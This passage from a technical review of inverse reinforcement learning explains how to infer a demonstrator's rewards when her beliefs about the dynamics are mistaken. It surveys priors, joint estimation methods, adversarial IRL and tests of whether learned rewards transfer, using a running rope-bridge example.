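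The lower limit matters so much because her choices may hardly depend on $x$. If she expects to fall once in a hundred crossings, changing $x$ by 10 changes the value of the bridge by only 0.1, so a wide range of values fits her choices almost equally well. If she expects to fall on half of her crossings, the range is 50 times narrower. The posterior for each belief adds up the contributions from all the values of $x$ in its range, so it favours beliefs with wide ranges.

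### A closed noodle shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used uniform priors with fixed limits and kept the whole posterior instead of a single best explanation. Their agents walk around a small grid of restaurants. They know how their moves work but, like the person who walked to the closed café, may be wrong about which places are open, and so about where their actions lead. They may also overvalue immediate pleasures, so that a nearby donut shop tempts them away from their plan. The algorithm tries a grid of values for beliefs, tastes, impatience and randomness, and computes the posterior probability of every combination.

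In one episode, an agent takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. She may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or she may have been avoiding the donut shop on the shorter route. The posterior gives some probability to both explanations, and it links her tastes to her beliefs. She probably likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes them.

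Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk in their own words. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three the model rated highest. The model rated temptation below false beliefs and simple preferences because temptation produces this walk only for a narrow range of tastes.

In another test, an agent chose donuts on two outings and the café on one. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the agent really preferred the café. Of 50 people, 54 percent agreed, with a reported margin of 7 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin. People's guesses are a weak standard because people could share the model's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues consider finding a better standard a priority for later work.

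### A prior that expects the demonstrator to be right

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior that favours accurate beliefs. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a candidate reward and of candidate beliefs $P_B$ together. The prior is

$$\Pr(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda \sum_{(s,a,s') \in D} \log P_B(s'|s,a)\Big).$$

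It gives more weight to beliefs under which the recorded outcomes were likely, and $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the learner takes the demonstrator to be. The learner then looks for the $\theta$ with the highest posterior probability, which means maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a|s) + \lambda \log P_B(s'|s,a)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the soft-optimal policy for the candidate reward and beliefs.

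With $\lambda = 0$, the learner uses only the choices. With $\lambda = 1$, it assumes that a single model produced both the choices and the outcomes, much as Anderson and colleagues did for tennis serves. A very large $\lambda$ fixes the beliefs at the observed frequencies wherever the record has data, as the two-stage method does. This prior contains a term for every recorded step, so it doesn't lose influence as data accumulate, as most priors do.

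To improve $\theta$, the learner needs to know how the probability of each recorded action changes with it:

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = \nabla Q(s,a) - \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_\theta(\tilde a|s)\, \nabla Q(s,\tilde a).$$

An action becomes more likely when its long-run value rises faster than the average value of the actions available. That value can rise in two ways. For the reward parameters,

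$$\nabla Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and for the parameters of the beliefs,

$$\nabla Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \cdot \gamma \sum_{s'} V(s')\, \nabla P_B(s'|s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Both averages are over futures that begin with $a$ in $s$ and then follow $\pi_\theta$ under the believed dynamics. The learner can therefore explain an action the demonstrator often takes by raising the rewards that follow it, or by changing the believed dynamics so that valuable states are more likely to follow it.

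Suppose the learner starts from the real odds, $p = 0.80$, and the true worth of a fall, $x = -10$. It then predicts that the traveller takes the bridge on 12 percent of trips, but she takes it on 73 percent, so the learner has to raise its estimate of the bridge's value. Raising $x$ by 1 adds 0.2 to that value, and so does raising $p$ by 0.01. Her choices give no evidence for one change over the other. Wei and colleagues make the general point that, without some regularisation, the learner can't tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics.

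In large tasks the learner can't calculate these averages exactly, so it estimates them by simulation. Each round has four steps:

1. Improve the policy for the current reward inside the current model $P_B$.
2. Simulate some futures that begin with the demonstrator's recorded actions, and others that begin in the same states with actions from the learner's policy.
3. Raise the rewards along the futures that begin with her actions, and lower them along the others.
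4. Change the model so that her actions lead to more valuable states and the policy's own actions to less valuable ones, while $\lambda$ keeps it close to the recorded outcomes.

### The prior on the rope bridge

The bridge really holds 80 percent of the time, while the traveller believes 95. For any $p$ below 1, some $x$ reproduces her choices exactly, so the first term of $\mathcal{L}$ can reach its maximum whatever $p$ is. Only the recorded outcomes distinguish one $p$ from another, and the average of their log-probabilities,

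$$0.80 \log p + 0.20 \log (1-p),$$

is highest at $p = 0.80$. The learner returns $x = +5$ and again concludes that she likes falling.

This happens for every positive $\lambda$, because even a weak prior determines the result when nothing else favors a different one, although with a very small $\lambda$ the numerical search may stop too early to reach it. If the bridge really did hold 95 percent of the time, the same calculation would give 0.95 and −10. The prior therefore helps when only the learner is ignorant of the dynamics, but when the demonstrator is mistaken about them, it causes the method to attribute her mistake to her preferences.

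The strength of the prior starts to matter once something restricts the reward. Suppose the learner knows that a fall is worth no more than 0, so only beliefs of 0.90 or more fit her choices exactly. Lowering the estimate below 0.90 then makes it more accurate but worsens the fit. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the estimate is $p = 0.90$. With $\lambda = 1$ it is about 0.875, and the predicted share of bridge trips falls to 68 percent. With $\lambda = 10$ it is about 0.83, and the share falls to 57 percent. In all three cases, the estimated worth of a fall is 0. With that estimate and the real odds, both routes would be worth 8, although under her true reward the road is better by 2.

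None of these settings reaches 0.95, because the prior assigns low probability to all overconfidence. A prior centred on the mistakes people usually make would do better. With Hong and colleagues' model of the illusion of control and a distortion power of 2, the learner would infer a belief of 0.94 and a worth of −7 for a fall. But someone would have to estimate the right power from other evidence. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased demonstrators to future work.

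### Why an accurate model can produce a cautious policy

Wei and colleagues' main claim is about the policy rather than the reward. They argue that a learner with a strong prior that the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate ends up with a policy that copes well with gaps in the data.

For a soft-optimal policy, $\log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Adding this up along the recorded trajectories, with discounting, and substituting the definition of $Q$ makes most of the $V$ terms cancel. The discounted log-probability of the choices becomes

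$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big] + G,$$

where $G$ is the discounted sum of the differences between the value of the next state under the model and its value under the real dynamics. When $\lambda$ is large, the model is accurate for the recorded actions and $G$ is close to zero.

The remaining expression is the total reward of the demonstrator's recorded behaviour minus $V(s_0)$, the expected value of the learner's own policy in the model. The model affects only $V(s_0)$, which is subtracted, so the learner improves the fit by making the model as unfavourable as possible. The prior prevents this where there are data, but elsewhere the model can become pessimistic, and a policy that plans with it avoids untested actions.

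At the gorge, the untested action is climbing the old ladder. The traveller avoids it, which pushes the joint method's estimate of the dynamics towards one where the ladder breaks. Zeng and colleagues' offline method produces similar caution by adding a hand-designed penalty for unfamiliar actions.

The resulting policy is sensible, but the fitted model no longer describes the traveller's beliefs well. If she avoids a sound ladder because she hates climbing, a learner that inferred she thought it was broken would choose the ladder for her as soon as it was told the ladder was safe.

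Wei and colleagues also bound the gap in performance between the learner and the demonstrator in the real environment:

$$|J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,(C+1)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_P}.$$

Here $J$ is the discounted total of reward and entropy. The policy error $\epsilon_\pi$ is the average negative log-probability that the learner's policy gives to the demonstrator's actions, and $\epsilon_P$ is the average KL divergence between the real and estimated dynamics on the state–action pairs the demonstrator visits. The constant $C$ bounds how much more often the learner visits any pair than she does, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

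The bound shows why accuracy matters in long tasks, since its second term grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. But the bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 1$ and a divergence of 0.0001, the second term is about 280 times $R_{\max}$, while the values of two policies can differ by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$.

The bound also compares the two policies under the inferred reward, so it doesn't show whether that reward is correct. With $p = 0.80$ and $x = +5$, the learner has the right dynamics and takes the bridge exactly as often as the traveller does, so the gap in performance is zero. Under the traveller's true reward, however, both would do better always taking the road.

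### Tests on grids and simulated robots

Wei and colleagues gave the learner 100 trajectories of 50 steps, in which an expert walks from the lower left corner of a five-by-five grid to a goal in the upper right. They expressed the reward as each cell's probability of being the target, so the correct value for the goal is 1. With $\lambda$ set to 0.001, 0.5 and 10, the estimates for the goal were 0.21, 0.43 and 0.41 respectively, compared with 0.36 for a two-stage method. The rest of the probability lay close to the goal for the two larger values of $\lambda$, but some of it lay much further away for the smallest value and for the two-stage method.

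The learned models also differed. Diagonal moves are impossible in this grid, but the model with $\lambda = 0.001$ often predicted them, usually toward the goal. This false optimism is expected from the gradients. The two-stage model also predicted many diagonal moves, but in no particular direction. According to Wei and colleagues, the smallest $\lambda$ corresponds roughly to Herman and colleagues' joint estimation method, which has no such prior or a very weak one.

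The larger tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is a standard benchmark for robot control. The learners had to make three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, run or hop. Each learner received 10 expert trajectories and one of three larger sets of transitions of varying quality, giving nine settings across the three robots. Wei and colleagues trained with five random seeds in each setting and weighted the model's accuracy 100 times as heavily as the term that changes the model to explain the expert's choices.

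Wei and colleagues tested the full algorithm and a simpler version that keeps only the pessimistic part of the model update. Their algorithms beat the alternatives in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. The exception was HalfCheetah with the *medium-replay* data, where Zeng and colleagues' method was clearly better. Wei and colleagues suggest that these data cover so little of the expert's behaviour that a worst-case model becomes too pessimistic. The full algorithm did better than the simpler one in seven settings, but its training was less stable, alternating between near-optimal and mediocre performance.

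These are good results for imitation from limited data. However, the experiments compared how well the robots moved, not how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, and no experts were deliberately given mistaken beliefs. A method could therefore score well here and still make the error in the rope bridge example.

### Ratings of a robot by people who misunderstand it

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) designed a method for the kind of mistake that the accuracy prior rules out. A person watches a robot and rates what it does. For example, she may give a robot vacuum cleaner a low rating for skipping the living room, without knowing that it gets stuck on hardwood floors. The learner knows how the robot really works but not what she believes about it.

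The method assumes that she works out what she would expect the robot to do, given her reward and her beliefs, and rates the robot by how well it matches. For a demonstration of $n$ steps, her average rating is

$$g_{\max}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i|s_i)\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the top rating and $\pi$ is the policy she expects. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. Gong and Zhang put a Gaussian prior on the weights and a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior for lists of probabilities, on each of her transition distributions. The algorithm then adjusts a simpler distribution over weights and beliefs until it approximates the posterior.

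Under this model, ratings depend on the traveller's reward and beliefs only through the policy she expects, so they separate the two no better than choices do. With a top rating of 10, she would give a robot 7.3 for taking the bridge and 2.7 for taking the road, whichever point on the curve describes her. Selecting a point therefore depends on the priors and the limited form of the reward. Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't apply directly to their method, because it assumes a known way of planning, but they accept that the ambiguity remains.

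The method worked well in simulation. The environment was a seven-by-seven grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The raters believed either that a robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped or that all four commands were rotated. The table shows the Euclidean distance between the estimates and the truth.

| Method | Reward error, swapped | Reward error, rotated | Belief error, swapped | Belief error, rotated |
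|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Variant of Herman and colleagues' method | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, beliefs fixed at the real dynamics | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, beliefs fixed at the real dynamics | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

With swapped commands, both methods that fixed the beliefs inferred preferences opposite to the true ones.

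Gong and Zhang also ran a study with people, in which a robot fetches coffee in the rain and can use an umbrella at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a robot on wheels, with 12 valid participants in each group. On a five-point scale, the humanoid group rated a spill with the umbrella as more likely than the other group did (3.58 against 2.92), although the experimenters had made the humanoid less likely to spill. The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

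From the ratings alone, the method inferred both differences in the right direction. The version with fixed beliefs inferred the difference in preference in the wrong direction. This is the most direct test of joint estimation on real people's mistakes described here, but it checks only two comparisons between small groups, and random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time.

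### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals, which often behave suboptimally in experiments. *Inverse rational control* assumes that an animal acts rationally on a flawed internal model and tries to infer both the model and the animal's rewards.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) starts with a family of models that have the same physics but different parameters. The parameters $\theta$ cover the animal's rewards, the noise in its senses and its assumptions about how the world responds. The method first trains a single neural network to act well for any $\theta$ in the family. The network can then be used to predict how an animal with a given $\theta$ would behave without solving a new planning problem.

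The researcher sees the true state of the world and the animal's actions, but not what the animal perceives. The algorithm therefore samples 50 possible sequences of perceptions, works out what the animal would have believed at each moment, and adjusts $\theta$ to make the perceptions and actions more likely. It repeats these steps until the estimate of $\theta$ settles. The real dynamics have separate parameters, which the researcher knows, so the algorithm can ignore them when it fits $\theta$. Unlike the accuracy prior, this method doesn't pull the estimate of the animal's beliefs towards the truth.

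Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a task in which an animal in virtual reality steers towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly and disappears. The ground has no landmarks, so the animal has to estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground, and it earns a reward if it stops close enough to the target. The estimated parameters closely matched the true ones, but all the animals were simulated with models from the family that the method assumes.

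The fixed family serves the same purpose as a prior in other methods. The researcher also knows roughly what the animal wants, since it is rewarded for stopping near the firefly, and each new target position acts a little like a new task with a known goal. Wei and colleagues object that the approach can't be used in general settings where nobody knows the family of tasks in advance. Most behaviour outside a laboratory fits that description, but the limitation matters less inside one. In 2022, *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applied a similar approach to experiments in which a person follows a target with a cursor. It estimates the person's perceptual uncertainty, the cost of effort, and parameters for how the person's internal model differs from the real one.

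### Evidence from 2026 that beliefs change feedback

Most of these methods assume that people's feedback depends on what they believe about the dynamics. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this assumption in a randomised experiment with 211 people, most of them students. The participants helped plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid with holes. Some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf move, so participants couldn't correct their beliefs by watching.

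Participants chose between an elf's routes, corrected them, or placed obstacles to make the elf replan. Those who had read that the ground was slippery gave feedback that favoured safer routes, and the effect didn't differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback. Switching from comparisons to corrections would therefore not protect a learner from the effects of people's mistaken beliefs.

Participants' stated beliefs explained only part of the effect, so asking about beliefs may not be enough to correct for them. Shaheen and colleagues asked participants how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. The part of the effect explained by their answers was about 0.59 standard deviations of the feedback score when the map showed grass and 0.33 when it showed ice. The part their answers did not explain was 0.48 and 0.66, respectively. One rating on a five-point scale may be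 too crude a measure of belief, or the instructions may have changed the feedback in some other way, for example by suggesting which routes the experimenters wanted.

Shaheen and colleagues propose no method of inference. They refer readers to earlier work, including the joint methods of 2016 and 2020.

*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on inferring rewards that switch or drift over time. It reports how the internal rewards of mice changed as they learned a labyrinth, and its models predicted actions held out from the fitting. But a mouse in a new labyrinth is presumably also learning where the passages lead. A method that assumed the mouse knew this from the start would record its improving beliefs as a change in its rewards, and could still predict its next turn correctly.

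## Checking the inferred reward and using it under other dynamics

An inferred reward can reproduce every recorded choice and still be wrong, so a useful check must go beyond those choices. An analyst can simulate demonstrators, hold out whole tasks for testing, wait for the environment to change, or repeat the inference under other assumptions.

### Simulated demonstrators with known rewards

To test an inference method, the analyst invents a reward and a set of mistaken beliefs, computes the resulting policy, and gives the method only the choices that policy produces. A simulated traveller might value a fall at −10 and believe that the rope bridge holds 95 percent of the time, when it holds 80 percent. A method that assumes she knows the real odds fails the test because it infers a value of +5 for the fall.

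The same method would pass if every simulated traveller knew the odds. In the experiments on adversarial IRL and on active selection described below, the experts all plan using the real dynamics, so those experiments can't expose this failure.

Simulated demonstrators also tend to plan just as the method assumes. Suppose the real traveller is twice as sensitive to differences in value as the standard soft-optimal policy. With a belief of 95 percent and a fall worth −10, she takes the bridge on 88 percent of trips. A learner that knows her belief exactly but assumes the standard sensitivity infers that taking the bridge is worth 10 to her, and therefore that a fall is worth +10. The analyst would see this error only by simulating some travellers who plan differently.

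The distance between two tables of rewards can be misleading, so it is more informative to plan with the inferred reward under several target dynamics and score each resulting policy by the true reward.

### Held-out tasks

Suppose the learner is choosing between two models of the traveller. In one, the traveller believes the bridge holds 95 percent of the time, and a fall is worth −10. In the other, she knows the real figure is 80 percent, and a fall is worth +5. Ordinary trips can't separate the two models, even if the learner holds some back for testing.

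The learner has to hold out a task with different stakes and a known reward, such as the game in which the penalty for a fall is 30. The first model predicts that the demonstrator takes the bridge half the time, and the second predicts that she takes it about once in 400 trips. A single crossing is therefore about 200 times as likely under the first model as under the second.

A model can win this comparison and still be wrong. If her real belief is 93 percent, the 95 percent model still wins easily, but a fall is worth only −4.3 to her. She may also have a motive that the analyst left out. Suppose she knows the real odds and enjoys using the bridge, which adds 1.5 to its value. With a safety net that makes a fall worth 0, she takes the bridge on 82 percent of trips, the same as if she believed the 95 percent figure. The two explanations predict different behavior in the game with the penalty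 of 30, where she crosses on about 1 percent of trips if she enjoys the bridge and on half of them if she believes the 95 percent figure.

### Predicting the response to a change

Economists often infer preferences in order to predict what people will do under untried conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax rate had varied too little to estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to predict the outcome under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such predictions are most valuable when a reform has no precedent,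 but then the only way to test them is to carry out the reform.

Suppose the bridge deteriorates until it holds only half the time, and the traveller reads a notice saying so. She should still take the bridge on 38 percent of trips if a fall is worth +5 to her, but on only 0.03 percent if it is worth −10. Ten trips in a row by road would favour −10 over +5 by more than 100 to 1.

A change can help tell the two explanations apart only if it affects the chance of a fall or its consequences. If a toll lowers the worth of the road from 8 to 7, for example, the bridge is still worth 9 to her under either explanation, and both predict that she now takes the bridge on 88 percent of trips.

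She also has to know about the change, as with the repaired bridge. If she never sees the notice but the learner assumes she read it, the learner infers a reward of +8 for a fall.

### Varying the assumed beliefs

The cheapest check needs no new data. The learner repeats the inference for each belief that the traveller might plausibly hold and looks at what changes. If $p$ is the believed chance that the bridge holds, her choices imply

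$$x = \frac{9 - 10p}{1-p}$$

for the worth of a fall. The last column of the table shows how often a soft-optimal planner with that reward would take the bridge once it holds only half the time.

| Chance of a safe crossing that the learner attributes to her | Inferred worth of a fall | Value of the bridge at the real odds of 0.80 (road: 8) | Share of trips over the bridge if it worsens to 0.50 |
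|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +5 | 9.0 | 38% |
| 0.85 | +3.3 | 8.7 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 8.0 | 5% |
| 0.95 | −10 | 6.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.97 | −23.3 | 3.3 | less than 0.0001% |

If the bridge will hold with probability $p_T$ when someone uses the reward, its value is $10 - (1-p_T)/(1-p)$, so the bridge is better than the road exactly when the chance of a fall is less than twice what she believed. The analyst may be able to judge the ratio of these two chances even without a good estimate of $x$.

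One can use such a table to choose a policy by following Lazzati and Metelli's rule of minimising the worst possible loss. They define the *uninformativeness* of the data for a given task as the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can guarantee. Their definition assumes that the learner knows the dynamics behind its data, but the rows of the table can serve as the set of candidate rewards.

At the real odds of 0.80, always taking the road loses 1 if the top row is right, and always taking the bridge loses 4.7 if the bottom row is right. Taking the bridge on 18 percent of trips limits the average loss to 0.82, whichever row is right. At odds of 0.50, the road is the better choice in all five rows, so the uninformativeness is zero and the same data are sufficient for this decision, though not for the one at 0.80.

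Lazzati and Metelli point out that when a learner must output a single reward instead of a policy, the reward with the smallest worst-case error need not be one of the candidates. If her belief could be either 80 or 95 percent, that reward assigns −2.5 to a fall, halfway between +5 and −10, although neither belief supports that value.

This check covers only the possibilities the analyst thought to include. The table varies one probability and doesn't consider whether the demonstrator gave in to temptation, planned carelessly or liked bridges. In a task with thousands of transition probabilities, changing them one at a time can also miss errors that matter only in combination.

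### Why a good fit in one environment may not carry over

The wrong reward of +5 does little harm as long as the road is open. When the bridge holds half the time, a planner that always picks the best option values crossing at 7.5 and correctly takes the road. But if a landslide closes the road, the choice is between crossing the bridge and staying at home, which is worth 0. If the bridge now holds 40 percent of the time, the planner values crossing at 7 and sends her across, though crossing is worth −2 under her true reward. Even if the bridge has collapsed, the planner chooses the gorge over home, because it values falling at +5.

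An inferred reward can also fail to carry over when the demonstrator's beliefs are correct, if the learner has assigned the reward to the wrong thing. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. A learner may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. That predicts her behaviour well until a year when the vaccine doesn't work against the circulating virus, when the learner would still get her vaccinated.

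Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of a shaped reward that produces the wrong plan after the dynamics change. From a starting room, button $a$ leads to room A and button $b$ to room B. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best plan is to press $a$ every time. A shaped reward that gives +1 for pressing $a$, −1 for pressing $b$ and 0 for returning produces the same plan. If the buttons' wires are swapped, the best plan under the true reward is to press $b$. Under the shaped reward, it is still to press $a$, which now leads to room B.

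### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL to separate the reward from the shaping. The method trains a policy alongside a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's own. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a|s)\,e^{-f}}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $g$ the candidate reward and $h$ a candidate potential. Each round has three steps:

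1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what happens.
2. Adjust $g$ and $h$ so that the classifier separates the two sets of steps better.
3. Improve the policy, using $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as its reward. This equals $f - \log\pi$.

Once the policy matches the demonstrator's, the classifier can only guess, so $D$ is one half everywhere and $f$ equals the logarithm of her choice probability. If $f$ could be any function of the state and the action, the method would stop there, with the reward $\log\pi(a|s)$, which merely encodes her habits. The restricted form of $f$ is meant to prevent that. In a deterministic environment, with a true reward $r$ that depends only on the state, her log-probabilities equal $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, and so

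$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

One solution is $g = r$ and $h = V$. For any other solution, $V - h$ must be the same at all states the agent can reach in one step from $s$. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state leads to both of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their *decomposability* condition is that all states are linked. When it holds, $V - h$ is the same everywhere, and $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant.

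The condition can fail in ordinary tasks. For example, a piece might have to move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard on every turn. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no chain links the two colours. If the reward of every white square rises by 1 and that of every black square falls by 1, the changes alternate in the same order whatever route the piece takes, so they don't affect its choices and the learner can't detect them. But if a new rule lets the piece stay where it is, a planner using this reward may keep it on a white square forever. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay put in every state can satisfy the condition.

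Randomness in the environment causes a different problem. When the classifier does no better than chance, $f$ has to equal $\log\pi(a|s)$ for every outcome of an action. In the rope bridge example, $h$ would then need to have the same value for a fall and a safe crossing. Fu and colleagues suggest treating $f$ as a noisy estimate in random environments, but their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

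Like the other model-free methods, adversarial IRL infers the wrong reward when the demonstrator is wrong about the dynamics. If a player is wrong about which button does what and keeps walking away from the goal, the method assigns reward to the places where she ends up.

In the simplest test, on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, the version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. Its policy was also optimal after the transition table was replaced. With the new table, a version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random choice. In a maze whose opening moved from one side to the other, the state-only version was the only one that reached the goal consistently.

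In the test with the four-legged robot that loses two legs, the inferred reward was useful but much less effective than the true reward. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 130, averaged over five runs, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a transferred policy.

Restricting the reward can also make imitation worse. On a running robot whose environment didn't change, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840, slightly above the expert's 1,811.

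### Later doubts about transfer

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that several later studies found that the method's rewards transferred poorly, and that critics blamed the decomposability condition or gaps in the proof. Zhang et al. defend the method using a different condition. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $I$ the identity matrix. They claim that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the method recovers the reward up to a constant if and only if $P^\pi - I$ has rank one less than the number of states.

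This condition looks too weak. It holds on the chessboard whenever the expert heads for one goal and then moves back and forth beside it, but the learner still can't detect the alternating error. The reason is that $P^\pi$ averages over the expert's actions, while the argument for transfer depends on how the actions differ.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the condition nearly always holds in large environments. They draw the transition probabilities at random from a prior that treats all distributions over next states as equally likely. Under this prior, almost any state can follow any other, whereas a robot or a driver can reach only a few nearby states in one step. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to cases where the analyst knows a little more, such as where some obstacles are.

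Their practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. They attribute much of the poor transfer to unstable training, and recommend inferring the reward with one reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and using it with another, soft actor-critic. Proximal policy optimisation learns only from data the current policy has just produced, which keeps the inference stable. Soft actor-critic reuses old data, so it learns faster in the new environment. They report that this combination improves transfer significantly.

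### When the demonstrator and the learner act in different environments

Adversarial IRL needs access to the demonstrator's environment during training. Viano and colleagues study a learner without that access. The learner receives only a record of how often the expert visited each state, and it has to act in a different environment. For instance, an autonomous car might learn from recordings of a driver whose car handles differently. The expert knows her own environment and acts optimally in it.

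The learner looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often in its own environment as the expert did in hers. Let $J_1$ be the discounted true reward it would earn if the expert had demonstrated in the learner's environment, and $J_2$ the reward it earns after learning from demonstrations in hers. Viano and colleagues prove that

$$|J_1 - J_2| \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

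As before, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $\Delta$ is twice the largest total-variation distance, here between the dynamics of the two environments. The paper suggests using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment needs to be.

For a total-variation distance of 0.01 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 1.8 when the discount factor is 0.9. This is a useful guarantee because total discounted reward can range from −10 to 10. When the discount factor is 0.99, the bound is 198, which is barely useful because the total discounted rewards of two policies can differ by at most 200.

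The abstract calls the bound tight, but the supporting example has a gap of only $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large, or 100 times when $\gamma = 0.99$. The example therefore shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that the bound's constant is tight.

The example can be restated using the gorge. Suppose the expert always takes a bridge that fails on 5 percent of crossings, while the learner has a new bridge that never fails, and can also jump. A safe crossing earns 1 at every later step, and a fall earns −1. To match the expert's record, the learner has to end up at the bottom of the gorge 5 percent of the time, which it can only do by jumping. If it couldn't jump, no policy would match the record. Viano and colleagues give a condition on the learner's transition table that shows when a matching policy exists.

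### The robust algorithm and its tests

The remedy that Viano and colleagues propose is to let an imaginary opponent account for the mismatch. During training, the learner's policy controls each move with probability $\alpha$. With probability $1-\alpha$, the opponent takes over and makes the worst possible move from the current state. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute how often the combined policy visits each state in the learner's environment.
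2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visited more often than that, and lower the reward of the others.
3. Solve the game between learner and opponent for the new reward.

The learner then acts without the opponent. In the example with the new bridge, setting $\alpha$ to 0.95 makes the opponent responsible for all the jumps, so the learner can always cross safely and loses nothing.

In general, the guarantee is weaker than for the ordinary method, because $2(1-\alpha)R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ is added to the bound above. The algorithm also needs a good choice of $\alpha$. Viano and colleagues recommend setting $1-\alpha$ to about half of $\Delta$, which requires a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

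The algorithm was tested on five kinds of grid. Moves were deterministic except for a chance of jumping to a random cell, which ranged from 0 to 20 percent for the expert and from 0 to 10 percent for the learner. The ordinary method did worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust method stayed close to a planner that knew the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it was too conservative. The main comparison uses the best of four values of $\alpha$ for the robust method, which overstates how well it would do in practice, since a user wouldn't know that value in advance. A version for continuous states also did better than its ordinary counterpart, relative entropy IRL, on a simulated grid.

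The bound measures the difference between two physical environments, so a mistaken belief doesn't count as a mismatch. If the traveller and the learner use the same bridge, $\Delta$ is zero no matter how wrong her beliefs about it are, and a learner that matches her record falls as often as she does.

### Choosing the environments in which to ask

A learner that can change the environment may avoid some of these problems by requesting demonstrations in the environments where they are most informative. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies which environments the learner should pick so that the inferred reward transfers to all of them after as few demonstrations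 as possible. Earlier theoretical work had shown that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward up to a constant, but not how to choose those environments.

Their method measures how strongly the expert's choices in an environment respond to each possible change in the reward. In a choice between the road and a bridge that holds with probability $q$, the information that one trip provides about the worth of a fall is

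$$\pi(1-\pi)(1-q)^2,$$

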